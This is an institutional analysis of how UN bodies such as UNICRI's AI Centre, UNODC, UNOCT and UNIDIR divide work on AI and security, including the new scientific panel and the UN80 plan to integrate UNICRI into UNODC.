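Two of the Advisory Body's recommendations became UN institutions. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution A/RES/79/325 of August 2025.

The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and summarises it in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution excludes employees of the UN system from membership, so the Centre's staff cannot join. They could still help indirectly, for example by publishing research that the panel uses.

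The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other participants discuss international cooperation on AI. The Advisory Body had proposed holding the Dialogue twice a year, but the Assembly made it annual. It set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's subjects include human rights, transparency and human oversight, which the Centre's guidance for police also covers.

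The Centre would most likely contribute to the panel and the Dialogue, again, through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which is to help support both. Any contribution from UNICRI would then be part of a collective effort, and outsiders would find it as hard to identify as they do in the white paper.

No separate role for the Centre is apparent so far. Beridze does appear in ITU's *AI governance dialogue roundtable lunch*, a list of participants at an AI for Good event, alongside ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and officials from UN Women and the UN's industrial development agency. Despite the similar name, nothing connects this lunch with the General Assembly's Dialogue. The list is evidence that ITU invites the Centre to discussions of AI governance beyond policing, but it does not record what Beridze contributed.

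## Who does what on AI and security in the UN, and what the Centre says about coordination

UN bodies divide their work on AI and security mainly by who uses the technology. The Centre deals with police, courts and criminals; UNIDIR and the Office for Disarmament Affairs deal with armed forces; and UNOCT deals with terrorists and the agencies that pursue them. This division is clear for a police facial recognition system or an autonomous weapon, but much less clear for a cyberattack, because investigators may not know for months whether a gang, a terrorist group or a government was responsible.

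UNICRI's main texts on AI describe what the institute wants to contribute but contain no plan for dividing up such cases. The division of work may change, since the Secretary-General announced in September 2025 that he planned to integrate UNICRI into UNODC.

### Five bodies and their tasks

| Body | Part in AI and security | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| The Centre | AI in policing, courts and prisons; misuse by criminals and terrorists | research, guidance, training |
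| UNODC | cybercrime and organised crime, including criminal use of AI | support for crime treaties, legal and technical assistance |
| UNOCT | terrorist use of AI, and AI as a tool against terrorism | coordination and training under the UN's counter-terrorism strategy |
| UNIDIR | military AI, and the effects of AI on conflict and arms control | research, conferences, training for diplomats |
| Office for Disarmament Affairs | weapons, including autonomous ones; how states behave in cyberspace | support for talks between governments |

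UNODC's work is the closest to the Centre's. Both deal with crime, but UNODC also supports the treaties in which governments agree on common rules. The newest is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which states began signing in Hanoi in October 2025. According to the United Nations' *CCPCJ35* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting of the UN crime commission, 76 states and the European Union had signed by 20 May 2026. Three states had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

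UNODC is preparing a legislative guide to help governments adapt their laws. States have also begun to discuss an additional protocol. The head of UNODC's cybercrime section linked it to "emerging forms of cybercrime", but the United States told the commission that it saw "no case for a protocol". If governments ever negotiate binding rules on AI-enabled crime, they are more likely to do it in these talks than in any forum that UNICRI runs.

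Like UNICRI, UNIDIR is a research institute that has its own statute and trustees and relies on voluntary contributions. But its audience is mostly diplomats and defence officials, and it has wide political support. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists 44 donors for 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. That year UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, with more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online, and briefed an informal meeting of Security Council members on AI.

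Intergovernmental talks on military AI are at an early stage. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the first informal exchanges at the UN, in June 2026. It suggests that these exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to agree on common norms.

Several UN bodies were already working on counter-terrorism before AI became an issue. UNOCT's *Strategic Plan and Results Framework for 2026-2028* traces the office's mandate to 2017. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, lists two older bodies: UNODC's Terrorism Prevention Branch, which dates from 1997, and the directorate that the Security Council set up in 2004 to help monitor whether states carry out its resolutions. Including UNICRI, at least four UN bodies work in this area.

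### Where the mandates meet

Suppose someone uses AI to write convincing messages to hospital staff, obtains a password and shuts down the hospital's computers. If a gang did it for money, it is cybercrime, which UNODC and the Centre work on. If a government ordered it, it falls under the talks on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which the Office for Disarmament Affairs and UNIDIR support. If terrorists hired the gang, UNOCT has an interest as well. The technical methods and much of the advice on prevention could be the same in all three cases.

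UNICRI and UNOCT have studied something close to the third case. UNICRI's *UNODA ICT Mapping Exercise ahead of the seventh session of the OEWG*, written around the turn of 2024, describes their joint study of terrorists on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines can't reach. The study covered marketplaces where criminals sell hacking as a service, and related channels on platforms such as Telegram and Discord.

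Work on two other subjects overlaps in a similar way. UNICRI has worked on disinformation and deepfakes, and in January 2023 it published a handbook on countering disinformation about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. UNIDIR studies how AI could change biological threats and supports work on preventing bioterrorism. Much of UNICRI's work on these subjects takes place outside the Centre, so coordination is a question within the institute as well as between institutes.

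These overlaps were already visible in the first compendium, the ITU volume of 2018, where UNIDIR and UNICRI each listed a problem that was at least partly the other's. UNIDIR wrote that AI could give both states and non-state actors a tool for asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side attacks a stronger one by unconventional means. UNICRI included the "autonomous use of force" among its concerns.

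### UNICRI's stated position

UNICRI's 2018 entry still contains the most explicit statement of the Centre's purpose. UNICRI found that there was no platform for discussing AI in law enforcement and national security, and offered to provide one. Agencies would use it to take stock of the technology, compare good practice, and discuss what policies or laws they might need. UNICRI also hoped to win international support for further action, but did not specify what action.

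The claim that discussion was missing was reasonable for policing but weaker for national security, because UNIDIR had been studying autonomous weapons since 2013 and states had held expert meetings on them from 2014 to 2016. UNIDIR made a similar claim about its own field in the same volume, writing that people had explored the effects of AI on international security "only cursorily or very narrowly". Neither institute mentioned the other in its entry.

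The claim that no international discussion of AI in policing exists has also become hard to maintain, partly because the Centre itself has held several global meetings with INTERPOL and produced a joint toolkit. The claim still appears on UNICRI's undated page *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

UNICRI comes closest to addressing coordination directly on that page. It lists "improved coordination" among the ways the Centre will increase understanding of AI's risks and benefits, and the "harmonization of stakeholders" among the Centre's methods. It does not explain whom the Centre would coordinate or how it would resolve overlaps. The partners it names include INTERPOL, ITU, the World Economic Forum and an engineers' association, but not UNODC, UNOCT or UNIDIR, although the list ends with "many more". "Coordination" seems to mean bringing people together, which a small institute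 can do without authority over them.

UNICRI had a better opportunity to discuss the division of labour in the mapping exercise, which the Office for Disarmament Affairs ran for a working group where states discuss the security of information technology. UNICRI explained that, because of its mandate, it focused mainly on cybercrime, "as well as related cybersecurity aspects". It then described its own projects, from cryptocurrency to prison rehabilitation, with one paragraph on the Centre's AI work. It did not identify gaps between UN bodies or suggest who should fill them, and it did not mention UNODC or UNIDIR. This may simply be because participants in a mapping exercise are mainly asked to describe their own work.

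In a summary of its reports to ECOSOC, UNICRI calls itself "an autonomous institute" that works in "specialized niches", and describes itself as a conduit for new ideas from inside and outside the UN. Taken together, the texts suggest the modest view that each body should keep to its specialism and share what it knows, and that the Centre should be the specialist for policing. UNICRI does not ask in any of them for a lead agency on AI and security, or for the power to direct other bodies.

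These are institutional positions, because UNICRI published them in its own name. By contrast, the 2019 article on the state of AI governance by Beridze and James Butcher represents their views rather than the UN's, because it is a signed article in an outside publication, the *RUSI Journal*. Beridze's speeches fall somewhere in between. He often gives them as head of the Centre, but the Board of Trustees presumably does not approve them as it does the institute's reports to ECOSOC.

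### Cooperation in practice

The Centre's cooperation with UNOCT is more developed than anything UNICRI has written about coordination. Their two joint reports of 2021 sensibly divided the subject into terrorists' misuse of AI and the use of AI against terrorists, matching the two halves of the Centre's remit. Publishing jointly also gave UN member states one set of advice when they might otherwise have received two.

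The partnership has extended beyond AI. In March 2026, UNOCT and UNICRI held a two-day course in New York on the UN's counter-terrorism architecture, including which UN body does what. UNICRI (2026) described the course as the first of its kind. The participants included the diplomats who follow counter-terrorism at their countries' missions to the UN. Their need for this training suggests that the system has become complicated.

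The Centre has practical partnerships with the UN police, who work with the same kind of officers as the Centre does, and with the UN's information technology office, which can help with tools that a research institute would struggle to build alone.

Cooperation of this kind requires a shared project and usually a donor, but the partners don't have to agree on general boundaries between their work. This is probably why the Centre can work closely with UNOCT, while links are much harder to find with UNIDIR, which covers some of the same subjects for a different audience.

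### Specialisation and duplication

There is a good case for keeping specialised bodies. A police chief who wants to buy facial recognition needs advice on human rights, evidence and public trust, while a diplomat negotiating on autonomous weapons needs to understand military command and the laws of war. One general office for AI and security would have to employ both kinds of expert anyway, and police forces might be less willing to share their difficulties with a body that also deals with weapons. The UN's white paper similarly found that states agree more easily on specific problems than on AI in general.

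The charge of duplication is also serious, and governments have made it too. When it addressed UNODC's counter-terrorism assistance in resolution 80/229, the UN General Assembly noted the importance of avoiding duplication. The Secretary-General counts about 70 UN entities with significant spending on peace and security. Just Security reports a concern that UN counter-terrorism work has "followed funds" instead of mandates, and finds little evidence that the work has been effective or good value for money.

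This last criticism is about the whole counter-terrorism system, not the Centre specifically, but it applies to any institute that depends on voluntary contributions. A donor who wants to support work on AI and terrorism can choose among several UN bodies, each with a reason to offer a project.

Two bodies duplicate each other's work when they give much the same advice to the same people, not whenever they study the same subject. Both can study deepfakes, for example, without duplication if one trains detectives and the other briefs arms negotiators. By this standard, the Centre and UNIDIR have mostly avoided duplication so far. The risk is greater between the Centre and UNODC, because both train police and prosecutors to deal with crime that involves new technology.

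UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026. In *A new home for AI governance* (2026), a UNIDIR interview for the launch, Director Robin Geiss said that efforts to govern AI often proceed in parallel, in communities that "do not connect effectively". He wanted better coordination and more informed dialogue rather than a single framework for everything. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's technology programme, added that few existing initiatives focus on international peace and security.

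UNIDIR's reasoning is much like UNICRI's in 2018, in that an important discussion lacks a forum and the institute offers to provide one. UNIDIR's version is more ambitious. It argues that no single forum covers AI's security implications comprehensively and continuously, and presents its centre as a permanent place to discuss them. Taken literally, "security implications" would include crime and terrorism.

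The programme is narrower than this and does not list policing, courts or organised crime. Its first area is AI in the military domain, where UNICRI has no comparable role. The second covers cyber issues, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and counter-proliferation, all of which UNICRI has worked on. The third covers general questions such as testing, transparency, data governance and human rights, which the Centre has addressed for police.

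UNIDIR promises that the new centre will "complement — not duplicate" existing initiatives in four ways, including by linking military, security and governance perspectives and by making it easier for developing countries to take part. These aims are reasonable, but they are not an agreement with any body doing related work, and the centre's page does not mention UNICRI. UNIDIR plans an advisory council and a consultative forum open to international organisations, and UNICRI could take part through either.

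For now, UNIDIR's new centre looks more like a consolidation of its own work than an expansion into the UNICRI Centre's field. UNIDIR calls it the umbrella for its existing work on AI, and most of the eight team members listed come from its current technology programme. A conflict with UNICRI could develop over the planned work on cyber issues, biosecurity and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). In November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review the new centre's first six months, which is too short a time to tell whether it reduces fragmentation or becomes one more forum.

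### The plan to move UNICRI into UNODC

The UN80 Initiative, the reform programme the Secretary-General launched for the UN's eightieth anniversary, could change the division of labour more than voluntary coordination could. It has produced two quite different ideas for the research institutes.

The first idea was to group UN bodies by function. A leaked memo from May 2025, published by the UN news site PassBlue (2025), listed options that included merging UNIDIR with the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) and further consolidation with other research and training institutes. It also raised the possibility of merging UNOCT with UNODC's counter-terrorism policy functions, or with all of UNODC.

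By September the Secretary-General had chosen to group the security institutes by subject instead. The United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025) sets out his plan to integrate UNICRI into UNODC and UNIDIR into the Office for Disarmament Affairs. UNICRI's expertise would become part of a "global network", and UNIDIR's analysis would inform negotiations and work in the field. He promised that both would keep their research independence, but did not explain how. The paragraph on the two institutes contains no estimate of savings and no mention of the Centre or AI.

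The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (November 2025) put the heads of UNODC and UNOCT in charge of the work package that includes UNICRI. The overall timetable ran to December 2026. The heads of UNODC, UNOCT, the Office for Disarmament Affairs and UNITAR sit on the reform's steering committee, but the heads of UNICRI and UNIDIR are not listed as members. The two institutes therefore had less direct access to the decisions about their future than the offices that would absorb them.

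Integration into UNODC would have advantages for the Centre. The United Nations credits UNODC with an "extensive field presence", which could bring the Centre's guidance to police forces that a small office in The Hague would not reach. UNODC also works more closely with governments, through the crime treaties, and has a larger part in coordination among UN bodies. The common approach to organised crime from the Chief Executives Board (2026) proposes a standing coordination mechanism led by UNODC. Its six joint actions include a database of legislation and a study of data sharing. None of the six is specifically about AI, and the Centre's staff could help to add that work from inside UNODC.

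The disadvantages are mostly about money and independence. In January, Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, described UNODC as under major budget pressure and without an executive director since November, though he expected a busy policy agenda (Tennant, 2026). An office in that position might cut a specialised AI team or move its staff to more urgent work. The Centre would also have to criticise police use of AI from within an organisation that depends on good relations with interior ministries. UNICRI has such relationships too, but at present its own trustees approve its programme.

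A related proposal would connect work on crime and terrorism by having the director responsible for UNODC's Terrorism Prevention Branch also report to the head of UNOCT. There is no equivalent link between crime and disarmament, the hardest boundary to bridge. Under the plan, UNICRI and UNIDIR would become parts of two separate offices, and it would still be unclear which office should handle a cyberattack by an unknown attacker.

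It is uncertain whether the plan will go ahead. The Secretary-General wrote that most of his structural proposals were for member states to decide, and Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026) repeated in May that they would make the final decision. Because ECOSOC adopted UNICRI's statute, a full merger would presumably need the consent of ECOSOC or the General Assembly. In April the Secretariat issued a guide to the status of all 31 work packages, but according to IISD's *UN Issues Comprehensive Guide to UN80 Work Packages* (2026), the accompanying briefing concentrated on other parts of the reform.

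UNIDIR's response suggests that the institutes may keep more autonomy than the original plan implied. In its July report, UNIDIR offered closer "strategic alignment" with the Office for Disarmament Affairs, well short of integration, while keeping the autonomy that its statute guarantees. Governments have shown that they will merge institutes when they agree on the purpose. On 3 September 2026, the General Assembly endorsed the merger of the UN System Staff College into UNITAR, with a target date of 1 January 2027 (UNSSC, 2026). But that merger joins two training bodies, and it does not settle whether a research institute on crime should belong to the office that runs the UN's crime programmes.
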